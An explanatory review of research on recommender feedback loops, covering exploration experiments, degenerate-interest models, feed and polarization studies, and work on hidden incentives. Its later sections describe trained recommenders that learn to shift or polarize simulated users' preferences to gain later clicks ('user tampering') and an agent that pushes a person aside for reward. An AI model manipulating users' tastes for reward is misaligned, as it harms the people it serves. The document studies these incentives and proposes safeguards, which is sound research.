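Pessimism made individual recommendations better, since the learner concentrated on videos it could predict well. But it also raised the share of recommendations from popular categories by a third and made sessions shorter. A larger penalty strengthened both effects. On a second dataset, the popular share rose only from 31 to 34 per cent and total reward did not change, so the size of the effect depends on the data.

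Gao and colleagues' remedy is the diversity term, which adds reward for reaching states where the old system had shown many different items. Users' real preferences are more likely to show in the log for those states. The term returned the popular share to about its level without pessimism and doubled session length.

The doubling depends heavily on the assumption that a simulated user quits as soon as the system repeats a category from the last four videos. Under that rule, a learner that varied its recommendations was bound to keep users longer. When the simulated users tolerated more repetition, other methods could do better.

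Real logs from 27,285 users of a video app and 120,322 Last.fm listeners are consistent with the assumption. Among people who were about equally active, those who watched or listened more repetitively were generally less likely to return the next day. This is a correlation, and people who are already losing interest may also consume less varied content.

Importance weighting gave the least popular mix of recommendations in the simulation, but it was unreliable. On the second dataset, its total reward was 3.6, compared with 10.9 with no correction. Gao and colleagues attribute the lower reward to the high variance of the weights.

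### What exploration is worth

Exploration collects the missing data directly by showing people items the system would not normally recommend, but companies find it hard to justify with an ordinary A/B test. Engagement falls immediately as people skip unfamiliar videos. The benefit comes months later, and it reaches both the treatment and control groups because they share a catalogue and usually a training log.

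*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments designed to get around this on a Google short-video platform with billions of users. One experiment divided the videos as well as the users. Five per cent of users saw only recommendations from one 5 per cent of the catalogue, and another 5 per cent of users saw only recommendations from a different 5 per cent. The proportions were kept equal because 5 per cent of users exploring the entire catalogue would hardly have affected it.

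One group had the normal system, and the other had a system that reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had enough positive interactions, it was no longer eligible for these places. The researchers counted only the interactions it received after that, when it had to compete normally.

| Positive interactions after the boost | Time allowed | Increase in number of videos (%) |
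|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | 119 |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | 59 |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | 48 |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | 51 |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | 54 |

The normal system had been missing future hits as well as niche videos. Some of the increase came from creators, who made more successful videos in the exploring half over time.

To test whether users benefit from a larger selection, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and it fell further when they hid more videos. The loss also grew over time. "Satisfied" means that a model predicted a good survey answer, which is closer to the user's own reward than view time is but is still a prediction. Su and colleagues infer that making more videos discoverable would increase satisfaction, though they warn that the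 effect may level off. The inference is plausible but indirect, because hiding random videos from people is not the same as helping them find new ones.

A separate experiment measured the value of exploration for training. As in YouTube's test, one model learned from exploring users and another from non-exploring ones, but the researchers served both models with the same non-exploring system, so any difference came from the data. The model trained on exploratory data made less uncertain predictions and produced higher satisfaction, and its advantage kept growing over three months. YouTube's test lasted only days, so its 0.07 per cent may understate the value of exploratory data.

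Reserved places are an imprecise method because they ignore how much data the system already has on a particular video. Su and colleagues also tested Thompson sampling, in which the ranking model replaces each prediction with a random draw from a range of plausible values. The draw is always close to the prediction for a well-known video but varies widely for a new one. In the pessimism example, the new video would rank first about six times in ten, and the order would become more stable as that video was shown more often.

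They used this method only to predict whether a viewer would finish a video. Over six weeks, positive interactions with recently published videos rose by 1.2 to 2.6 per cent, depending on the videos' age. Users responded positively to 1.25 per cent more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose. So exploration need not reduce satisfaction even in the short run, at least when the system explores videos that people might plausibly like.

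### A corrected log of the same reward

The derivation of the importance weight holds for any number logged as the reward. If the reward is clicks, a perfect correction gives the number of clicks the new policy would get. The correction removes the effect of which items the old system showed, but it doesn't make a click any more informative about how the viewer's evening went.

In the earlier example of three videos, viewers clicked most on the video that was worst for them, and three rounds of uncorrected training lowered the user's average value to −0.24. With enough data, exact correction would lower it to −0.5 in a single round. If the values were reversed, the same correction would raise it to 1, the best possible result, in a single round.

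## Do recommendations change what users want?

Most of the loops described so far would run even if viewers' tastes never changed, but tastes do change. Someone who watches football clips every evening for a month may end up wanting more football or get sick of it. A preference shift is a change in taste caused by the system's own choices.

Dean and colleagues point out that a typical recommender model estimates a list of numbers for each viewer's preferences and implicitly treats those preferences as fixed. If a viewer's clicks change, the model revises its estimate in the same way whether her preferences have changed or the old estimate was wrong.

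### A model in which clicks feed interest

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, worked out what could happen if tastes respond to recommendations. They give a single user a number $\mu_t(a)$ for her interest in item $a$ at step $t$. An item can be one video or a whole category, such as football. In their simulation, she clicks on an item she is shown with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$, so an interest of 0 means a 50 per cent chance of a click and an interest of 1 means 73 per cent. Her response then changes her interest:

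$$\mu_{t+1}(a) = \begin{cases} \mu_t(a) + \delta(a) & \text{if she clicks} \\ \mu_t(a) - \delta(a) & \text{if she ignores it} \end{cases}$$

When $\delta$ is positive, changes in the user's interest reinforce themselves. If she is more likely to click than not, her interest rises on average, which makes her next click even more likely. The table shows two items with $\delta = 0.01$, the largest value in the simulation. The figures are calculated from the update rule and ignore random variation.

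| Times shown | Chance of a click, item she starts out liking (%) | Chance of a click, item she starts out disliking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 27 |
| 100 | 83 | 17 |
| 200 | 91 | 9 |
| 500 | 99.4 | 0.6 |

Jiang and colleagues call her interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. They measure the distance over all items as

$$\|\mu_t - \mu_0\|_2 = \left(\sum_a \left(\mu_t(a) - \mu_0(a)\right)^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

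A user's interests are weakly degenerate if $\limsup_{t\to\infty} \|\mu_t - \mu_0\|_2 = \infty$ with probability 1, meaning that their distance from her initial interests eventually exceeds any bound but may shrink again. They are strongly degenerate if $\lim_{t\to\infty} \|\mu_t - \mu_0\|_2 = \infty$ with probability 1, meaning that the distance eventually exceeds any bound and stays above it. If a user clicked half the time whatever her interest, her interest would wander like a running count of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses. It would be weakly but not strongly degenerate, because it would eventually reach any distance but keep returning to its starting point.

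The paper's two theorems concern one item that the system shows for ever. Let $F(\mu, 0)$ be the probability that her interest does not rise at the next showing when it now stands at $\mu$. By Theorem 1, her interest is weakly degenerate if there is some threshold $\mu_\circ$ such that

$$F(\mu,0) < 1 \text{ for all } \mu \geq \mu_\circ \quad \text{and} \quad F(\mu,0) > 0 \text{ for all } \mu \leq \mu_\circ,$$

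along with a continuity condition. In words, an interest above the threshold always has some chance of rising, and one below it always has some chance of falling. The proof shows that a run of moves long enough to leave any given range has at least some fixed probability. With endless attempts, such a run is certain to happen.

Theorem 2 adds two conditions. The size of each step must have a limit, and the average step $\bar f(\mu)$ must point outwards at the extremes:

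$$\bar f(\mu) > \epsilon \text{ when } \mu \text{ is large enough}, \qquad \bar f(\mu) < -\epsilon \text{ when } \mu \text{ is low enough},$$

for some $\epsilon > 0$. Her interest then goes to plus or minus infinity and doesn't return.

Theorem 1 has such mild conditions that we can learn little about people from it. It applies to the coin-toss viewer and even to someone who tires of whatever she clicks, although she might take an astronomically long time to reach an extreme. The practical worry depends on the outward drift in Theorem 2, and whether people have that drift is an empirical question.

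The paper also describes users whose interests settle. If interest follows $\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\mu_t + b$, it grows exponentially when $k$ is positive but converges to $-b/k$ when $k$ is between −2 and 0. For example, with $k = -0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, it converges to 2 regardless of where it started or how often the system shows the item.

### Why the best click-getter is the fastest

Jiang and colleagues simulated five recommenders to see how the choice of recommender affects the speed of degeneration. Each recommender showed five items from a catalogue of 100 at each of 5,000 steps. Initial interests ranged from −1 to 1, and each item had its own $\delta$ between −0.01 and 0.01. The table lists the recommenders from fastest to slowest degeneration, averaged over 30 runs.

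| Recommender | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | The items with the highest $\delta$ |
| Oracle | The items she currently likes most, which it knows exactly |
| Thompson sampling | The items that come out highest when it draws a plausible click rate for each |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Items it has never shown, then those with the highest click rate plus a bonus for uncertainty |
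| Random | Any five items |

Under every recommender except the random one, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. The random recommender also pushed interests outwards, but slowly, because it shows each item only 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, showing one item 500 times takes about 10,000 steps.

Jiang and colleagues say that the Optimal Oracle maximizes both the speed of degeneration and long-run clicks. If a user starts out clicking an item 73 per cent of the time and her interest never changes, she will keep ignoring it in 27 of every 100 showings. If her interest changes with $\delta = 0.005$, she ignores the item about 92 times in total and then almost always clicks. With $\delta = 0.01$, she ignores it only about 46 times. In this model, users with extreme interests click most reliably, so a system gets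 the most clicks over the long run by making a user's interests extreme as early as it can.

This needs a qualification, because the Optimal Oracle looks only at $\delta$ and not at whether she likes the item. If she starts out disliking a fast-reacting item, repeated showings drive her interest down and the clicks stop. The simulation did show some interests becoming strongly negative under this recommender. A policy that truly maximized clicks would choose fast-reacting items that she already leans towards. (Whether ordinary training would find such a policy is a separate question.)

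When $\delta$ is negative, as it is for about half the items, a click lowers the simulated user's interest and a skip raises it. Her interest in these items drifts back towards zero on average, and hovers around the level at which she clicks half the time. Theorem 2 therefore doesn't apply to them, although Jiang and colleagues cite it to say that interest in every item goes to an extreme. Most of the recommenders find the items that don't bore her this way.

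An extreme interest isn't necessarily bad. Someone who discovers a documentary about cello makers and devotes her life to the craft has a degenerate interest by this definition. The model measures how far her interests have moved but doesn't measure whether she is better off.

### Remedies that work in the simulation

Exploration could slow degeneration by spreading recommendations over more items, but its effect depends on the amount. When Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the Oracle's ranking, a little noise made degeneration faster than no noise at all, and degeneration slowed again as the noise grew further. Without noise, the Oracle tends to stay with the items the user liked at the beginning. Noise makes it try others, and the user's interest in some of those reacts more strongly to clicks. A platform that explores a little to find what its users respond to could therefore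 speed up degeneration.

A larger catalogue slowed the random recommender and the two that learn from clicks, because they spread their recommendations over more items. It sped up both oracles, which had more fast-reacting items to choose from.

The most dependable remedy is to limit how often a user sees any one item, which requires a steady supply of new items. If the system shows five items at each step and no item may appear more than ten times, the catalogue has to gain at least one item every two steps. Jiang and colleagues tested catalogues of $100 + 5t^{\eta}$ items over 10,000 steps. With $\eta = 0.5$, which gives 600 items by the end, degeneration stopped under random choice and very nearly stopped under UCB. Thompson sampling needed $\eta = 1$, or five new items at every step. Both oracles degenerated at every growth rate tested.

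At $\eta = 1$ the catalogue gains as many items as the system shows. UCB gives priority to items it has never shown, so the user never sees the same item twice. The remedy works by preventing these repeats, which keeps any interest from moving by more than 0.01.

This probably doesn't carry over to a real feed. The model assumes that items are independent, so watching one football clip has no effect on her interest in the next. But if she is interested in football in general, the relevant item is the category, and a million new football clips don't enlarge the catalogue. Jiang and colleagues list the independence assumption as a limitation, along with the fact that nobody can observe interests directly.

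### Testing the idea on a menu of videos

More simulations can't settle which kind of drift people have. In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) found that film recommendations became steadily less varied, but their simulated users gave every film exactly the rating the system had predicted. Dean and colleagues found that most formal models in this field try to anticipate or control effects on users, and that there is room for more work on monitoring real interactions.

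If Jiang and colleagues' update rule described real people, someone who had just watched and liked a conservative video should pick more conservative videos from a balanced menu. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a YouTube-like website with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, participants started with an assigned video and then chose each later video from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. A balanced menu had two videos from each side of the issue, while a slanted menu had three that agreed with the video just watched and one that disagreed.

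The slanted menu changed what people watched. Among liberals, the share of chosen videos that were liberal was 6 percentage points higher with the slanted menu than with the balanced one. Among conservatives, that share was 12 points lower. If people had picked at random, the difference would have been about 12 points, so much of the change reflects which videos the menu offered.

The balanced menu is better evidence about taste because it offered everyone the same mix. The researchers randomly assigned people with moderate views to start with a liberal or a conservative video. On the balanced menu, the starting video did not detectably affect which side's videos they chose afterwards.

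This is evidence against a large, immediate preference shift, but it can't rule out the slow drift in the simulation. With $\delta = 0.01$, five clicks in a row raise the chance of the next click from 50 per cent to about 51, far too little to notice in an experiment like this. The value of $\delta$ was also chosen for a simulation, not estimated from people, so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes it. Participants also had to watch the starting video for at least 30 seconds, whereas in the model the drift depends on whether the user chooses to click.

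The experiments mainly tested whether the slant of the menu changed political attitudes, and it almost never did. The exceptions, both in the third experiment, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who started with a conservative video, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The fourth experiment, with about 1,000 people, removed choice and played some participants a sequence of increasingly extreme videos. Their attitudes changed no more than those of people who watched videos of constant extremity.

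Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, which is short compared with years of YouTube use. However, Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in the same journal and found that the median exposure was 101 seconds, yet many of the experiments had strong effects. The design could also detect persuasion, since moderates' attitudes moved slightly towards the side of their starting video when slanted menus followed it.

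### Changing a real feed

Longer experiments have mostly measured attitudes. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users during the 2020 American election. These users saw less uncivil language and more content from sources on the other side, but the researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarization (hostility towards the opposing party). In a related study during the same election, researchers replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. People used the platforms less, but the change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

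Both studies weakened or removed ranking for people who had already been exposed to it. If ranking's effects on attitudes persist after that change, the studies would not detect them, so these results don't establish that ranking hardly matters for attitudes.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some of them. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

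| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none of those in the last column are. Sample size doesn't explain the difference, because the group that started on the algorithm was three times as large. Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction when the algorithm was switched on. The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unaffected.

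The last row of the table suggests why switching the algorithm off had so little effect. The algorithm showed people more posts by political activists, and some people began to follow conservative ones. Users keep following such accounts after the algorithm is switched off. Gauthier and colleagues checked what participants would see on a chronological feed after the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people whose algorithm had been switched on than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed, an increase of 60 per cent. The recommendations had changed whom users chose to follow, and those choices then shaped their feeds even without the algorithm.

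This is the closest these experiments come to showing a preference shift in a live feed, but it has another possible explanation. A user may follow a new account because her taste has changed or because she has discovered an account she would have liked all along, and the log would be the same in both cases. There is also some doubt about the asymmetry, because people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may differ from everyone else in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as a stronger desire for control, and might react differently to the same posts.

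Seven weeks on either feed had no significant effect on affective polarization, but a more targeted experiment found an effect in a single week. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited American users of X in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 completed the study. For seven days, a browser extension rearranged their feeds as they loaded. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. These posts made up about a tenth of what people saw before the intervention. One experiment pushed them far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91 per cent, and a parallel experiment added more, which raised exposure by 23 per cent.

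The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American public feeling. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 per cent confidence intervals that come within 0.2 degrees of zero. But feelings moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, as expected if the posts were responsible. Three quarters of the participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

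The two X studies are compatible, since switching a whole feed on or off changes many things slightly, while the extension almost eliminated one kind of post. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that partisan feelings seldom change over short periods. According to a University of St.Gallen summary of their study, political identities may take much longer to change than the several weeks the experiment lasted.

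Some of the effects in Piccardi and colleagues' study were brief. In surveys shown within the feed, people reported feeling about 5 points angrier on a 100-point scale when the feed had more hostile posts, and about 5 points less angry when it had fewer. Neither difference was significant in the survey after the experiment. The researchers did not test whether the change in feelings towards the other party lasted beyond the following day.

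### Why the full loop remains untested

In a full feedback loop, recommendations change people's tastes, the changed tastes alter the log, and the next model learns from that log and makes new recommendations. These experiments test only part of the first step.

Most of these studies measured attitudes rather than tastes in content, and either can change without the other. Someone can become colder towards Republicans without wanting to read more about them, or start wanting more election videos without changing her mind about anything. In Jiang and colleagues' model, the user's interest in an item drifts. To detect that drift, Piccardi and colleagues would have had to check whether people who had been shown more hostile posts later preferred such posts when they had a choice. Their closest measure was engagement. People liked and reposted slightly more of their feed if they saw more hostile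 posts and slightly less if they saw fewer, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

The studies also covered short periods of 23 minutes, seven days and seven weeks. Whether seven weeks is long enough depends on how much each exposure changes a person, which none of these studies estimates. A drift too small to detect in a month could become large over five years, or it could level off, as in the version of the model where interests settle.

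The model also could barely adapt to the people it had changed. On X, a participant's clicks and follows affected her own feed because they became part of her state. But a few thousand participants add almost nothing to the log from which the next model learns, so the policy would have been practically the same without them. If a platform changed everyone's tastes at once, its log would change too, and creators would start making different things. Liu and colleagues' website was even less like this, because it didn't use people's viewing histories to personalize recommendations and drew on a fixed collection of videos.

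A platform could come closer to an answer by running a data-diverted test on two large groups of users. After a year or more of retraining, it would show both groups the same randomly chosen videos. If the groups then chose differently, the difference would have to come from the viewers, since neither model had selected the videos. The platform would still have to separate changed tastes from familiarity with what each model had been showing.

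## Does training reward a recommender for changing its users?

Training rewards a recommender for changing its users' tastes only when policies that cause the change score higher as a result. The training process then moves towards those policies. Proof that recommendations change tastes would not be enough to show that this is happening. A radio that plays songs at random, for example, will leave some listeners fonder of jazz, though nobody chose its playlist for that effect. A rewarded shift should grow as learning algorithms get better at finding it. Unrewarded shifts can still do harm, and removing incentives won't stop them.

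### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, define terms for this distinction. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

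Suppose football fans are easier to predict than people with broad tastes. A recommender scored on prediction accuracy would do better if more of its viewers became football fans, or if everyone else left. This incentive exists whatever the algorithm, but a myopic learner gets no credit for next month's accuracy, so it shouldn't learn to act on the incentive. Engineers who don't realize that the short horizon is preventing this may undo the protection by changing something that seems unrelated, such as how they choose between trained models.

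A large system may lack the data or capacity to find a strategy that exploits an incentive, so its failure to pursue the incentive doesn't prove that the incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### Two tests of myopia

In the prediction test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best forecast for each. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero on the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both then gives an expected total error of 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number raises its error to about 1.25 but removes the error on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25. A learner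 that only reduces its current error should not learn to do this, because the benefit comes one step later.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the previous move was, defecting gives half a point more than cooperating in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by a full point. Cooperating therefore gives a higher total reward for any learner with a discount factor above 0.5. The learners in the test have a discount factor of 0, so they should defect, and cooperation counts as failure. In a feed, cooperation would correspond to showing someone a less clickable video today so that she clicks more tomorrow.

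Plain myopic learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The rewards and the discount factor stayed the same, but learners in large populations often failed. They failed more often when the outer loop acted at shorter intervals.

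The reward table explains why. The myopic learning rule compares two moves in the same situation, where defecting earns more. The outer loop compares whole learners, each in a situation that its own earlier moves created. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round and one that always defects earns −1/2, so the outer loop copies the cooperators. This can happen even if the outer loop copies learners after every round and counts only that round's reward. A cooperator that switches to defecting earns 1/2 in that round and may be copied, but in the next round it earns −1/2 while the remaining cooperators still earn 0.

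Krueger and colleagues also found a failure without an outer loop. They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, with a discount factor of 0 and one move in ten chosen at random. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner settled into cooperating most of the time. This happened only when the researchers gave the learner one made-up memory of a bad result from defecting and a favourable first state. Otherwise it always learned to defect, so the result shows that such a failure is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

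This happens because the learner has no record of its previous move and keeps only one average for each action. When it mostly defects, most of its defections follow other defections and earn −1/2. This lowers its estimate for defecting until cooperating looks about as good.

A click model could make a similar mistake, although this is an inference that the paper doesn't test. Suppose new viewers click on both football and cooking 10 per cent of the time, but regular exposure to football raises its click rate to 15 per cent. Once most of the football rows in the log come from regular football viewers, a model with no access to viewing history would estimate click rates of nearly 15 per cent for football and 10 per cent for cooking, so it would show football to everyone, including newcomers. It would favour football because football changes people, even though training gave it no credit for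 anything after the click. A model with each viewer's full history would estimate 10 per cent for both categories among newcomers, so it would not favour football for them. Real models use a compressed history, so they fall somewhere in between.

### A toy news recommender

The proposed safeguard is context swapping. Each learner has a copy of the environment, and all the learners move to a different copy after every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner comes next, so cooperating gives a learner no advantage in the outer loop. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level without an outer loop, and no Q-learner cooperated more than half the time. The main exception was small populations with very short intervals, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

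Krueger and colleagues next built a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the system chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something according to her interests. If the user is of type $x$ and the top article is of type $\hat y$, two quantities change:

$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + 0.03\, W_{x,\hat y}, \qquad W_{x,\hat y} \leftarrow W_{x,\hat y} + 0.003$$

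Here $g_x$ is the user type's loyalty, which determines how often those users come back, and $W_{x,\hat y}$ is their interest in the article type. The simulation then rescales each user type's interests to a fixed total length, so when interest in one topic rises, interest in the others falls. Users therefore return more often when they like what they see, and they always become more interested in whatever the site puts at the top.

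The recommender is a small neural network that learns by ordinary supervised learning to predict which article a user will click. The researchers ran 20 recommenders at a time, with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate ones every ten steps. They ran 20 trials of each version, using the same random seeds for both.

With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner. Users' interests changed faster and moved further from where they began, and the mix of users changed faster too. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually made up nearly the whole audience.

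This alone doesn't show that the outer loop rewarded changing people. An accurate recommender keeps showing users their favourite topics, and in this simulation that strengthens their interest whether or not anything rewards it. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Users' interests shifted more with the outer loop than without it only when accuracy was above about 60 per cent, and below that they shifted less. They interpret this to mean that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive. The comparison is suggestive but confounded, because shifting people's interests also makes people easier to predict, so accuracy is partly a result of the shift.

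Here, context swapping made no significant difference to how fast or how far users changed under the outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the site start out identical but diverge, so the best recommendations differ between them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran the simulation with 100 random seeds. They found that swapping reduced the drift at first because it slowed learning, but later it made the recommenders more accurate, and users ended up drifting further. They also point out that each learner eventually returns to a copy it has used before, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

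### Long horizons and a penalty for shifting users

In those experiments, the individual recommenders were supposed to be myopic. Companies that train for long-term engagement deliberately give up that protection. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured the difference on simulated users and proposed a way to forecast a policy's effects before deployment.

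The forecast comes from a user model trained on an ordinary log of what people saw and chose. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences, a vector $u_t$, from her history. A fixed rule then predicts her next choice, giving higher probability to items that better match $u_t$. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the choices in the log. To forecast the effect of a new policy, the researchers let the policy recommend items to the model, draw a choice from the model's prediction, add that choice to the history and repeat. The model can therefore estimate how preferences change even though the log doesn't record them, provided the choice rule is roughly right. In the simulation, where the true preferences were known, the model did almost as well as an ideal estimator that was given the exact rule for how preferences change.

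A forecast does not determine which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining good preferences and instead choose "safe" ones for comparison. One option is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences she would have developed with a random recommender, which they use as an approximation to natural change. If $x_t$ is the item she chooses under the policy, the distance from safe preferences is

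$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

The first term is how much the user values the item with the preferences the policy has given her, and the second is how much she would have valued it if the policy had not changed her preferences. The distance is large when she likes the item only because of that change.

The simulated users all started with similar tastes, but users with certain other tastes made more predictable choices. A system could therefore get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes. The table gives the total value of the chosen items over a session, judged by three sets of preferences.

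| Judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic with penalty | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, long-horizon training produced 31 per cent more engagement than myopic training, but the items users chose under it had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The myopic policy shifted users' preferences in the same direction, though less far, and its score fell by almost two thirds when judged by initial preferences. Myopic training removed the reward for planning a shift, but satisfying users' current tastes still changed those tastes.

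The training reward for the penalized versions was the sum of all three rows. With the penalty, the long-horizon system chose items that suited users' initial preferences far better, but engagement was 30 per cent lower. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight loss. It might matter more to a company that adopted long-horizon training to raise engagement, because the penalized system also had lower engagement than the unpenalized myopic one.

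These figures come from training directly on the simulated users. When the researchers trained on the learned user model instead, the penalty worked almost as well. The model still ranked the penalized policy higher, but it overestimated the unpenalized policy's total over the three measures, at 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. Its error was larger for the unpenalized policy, the more important one to detect, possibly because that policy moves users into states the log barely covers.

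The baseline is also open to dispute. A random recommender influences people too, and a system that holds users to their initial preferences would resist changes they would welcome. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a looser rule that limits how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in a single step and in total over time. Both limits still require a baseline, and the paper acknowledges that the right one depends on a person's culture and stage of development.

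### User tampering

Long-horizon training can also produce strategies that look pointless when each recommendation is judged alone. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define "user tampering" as influencing a user's opinions or preferences to increase later engagement. Tampering is learnable if a change in the user could raise the system's expected reward. A system exploits it if, in some situation, its policy makes a different recommendation than it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. This definition separates rewarded shifts from accidental ones, although nobody can create that world with real people to make the comparison.

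In one experiment, a Q-learning system was trained on simulated users who each received 30 political articles, with each article coming from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The system earned one point per click, with almost no discounting of later clicks. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two kinds. The simulation assumed that showing partisan users an article from the opposing side makes them more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 75 per cent.

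As a rough illustration, suppose each right-wing article shown to the left-wing user raises her chance of clicking a left-wing article from 40 to 42 per cent. Showing her one loses 0.3 expected clicks immediately and gains 0.02 on each left-wing article that follows, so it takes 15 of them to make up the loss. Showing it therefore increases total expected clicks early in the session but reduces them in the second half. A learner with a discount factor of 0 would count only the immediate loss.

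The trained system behaved much like this. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing what the user liked. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter, which they seldom clicked, and mainly left-wing articles in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this strategy on centrists, because its articles had no polarizing effect on them. The same three phases appeared with user types that were not in the training data.

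Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had the best click rate. It earned a similar reward to the tampering policy, and they find it worrying that training consistently arrived at tampering anyway. Because tampering gained the system very little, though, a small penalty might have been enough to remove it.

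The polarizing effect is an assumption based on earlier research into exposure to opposing views. Real users may not react this way. In Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook experiment, seeing more content from the other side had no measurable effect on users' attitudes.

### Removing the incentive instead of penalizing the change

Farquhar and colleagues propose that training should simply ignore any reward a system gains by changing its users. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to damage it by acting on it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example. Let $Z$ be the delicate part, $S$ everything else, $a$ the action under consideration and $\bar a$ a harmless default action. In simplified form, the ordinary and path-specific objectives are

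$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(S_a, Z_a)\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[R(S_a, Z_{\bar a})\right].$$

The path-specific objective scores an action as if the user's tastes had developed under the default. In the tampering example, training would calculate all later clicks using the left-wing user's original 40 per cent. Showing her a right-wing article would still lose 0.3 clicks, with no gain to make up for it.

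In their example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and an ordinary learner pushes the person into the river. An agent trained with the path-specific objective takes the long path unless the person ends up in the river by accident. A recommender trained this way would likewise adapt to a user whose interests had changed, whereas Carroll and colleagues' penalty can discourage the change itself.

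Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Krueger's simulated news site by changing the score that the outer loop uses to choose between recommenders. They estimated users' default tastes in several ways, such as freezing them at the start or simulating them under random recommendations. Each version slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time.

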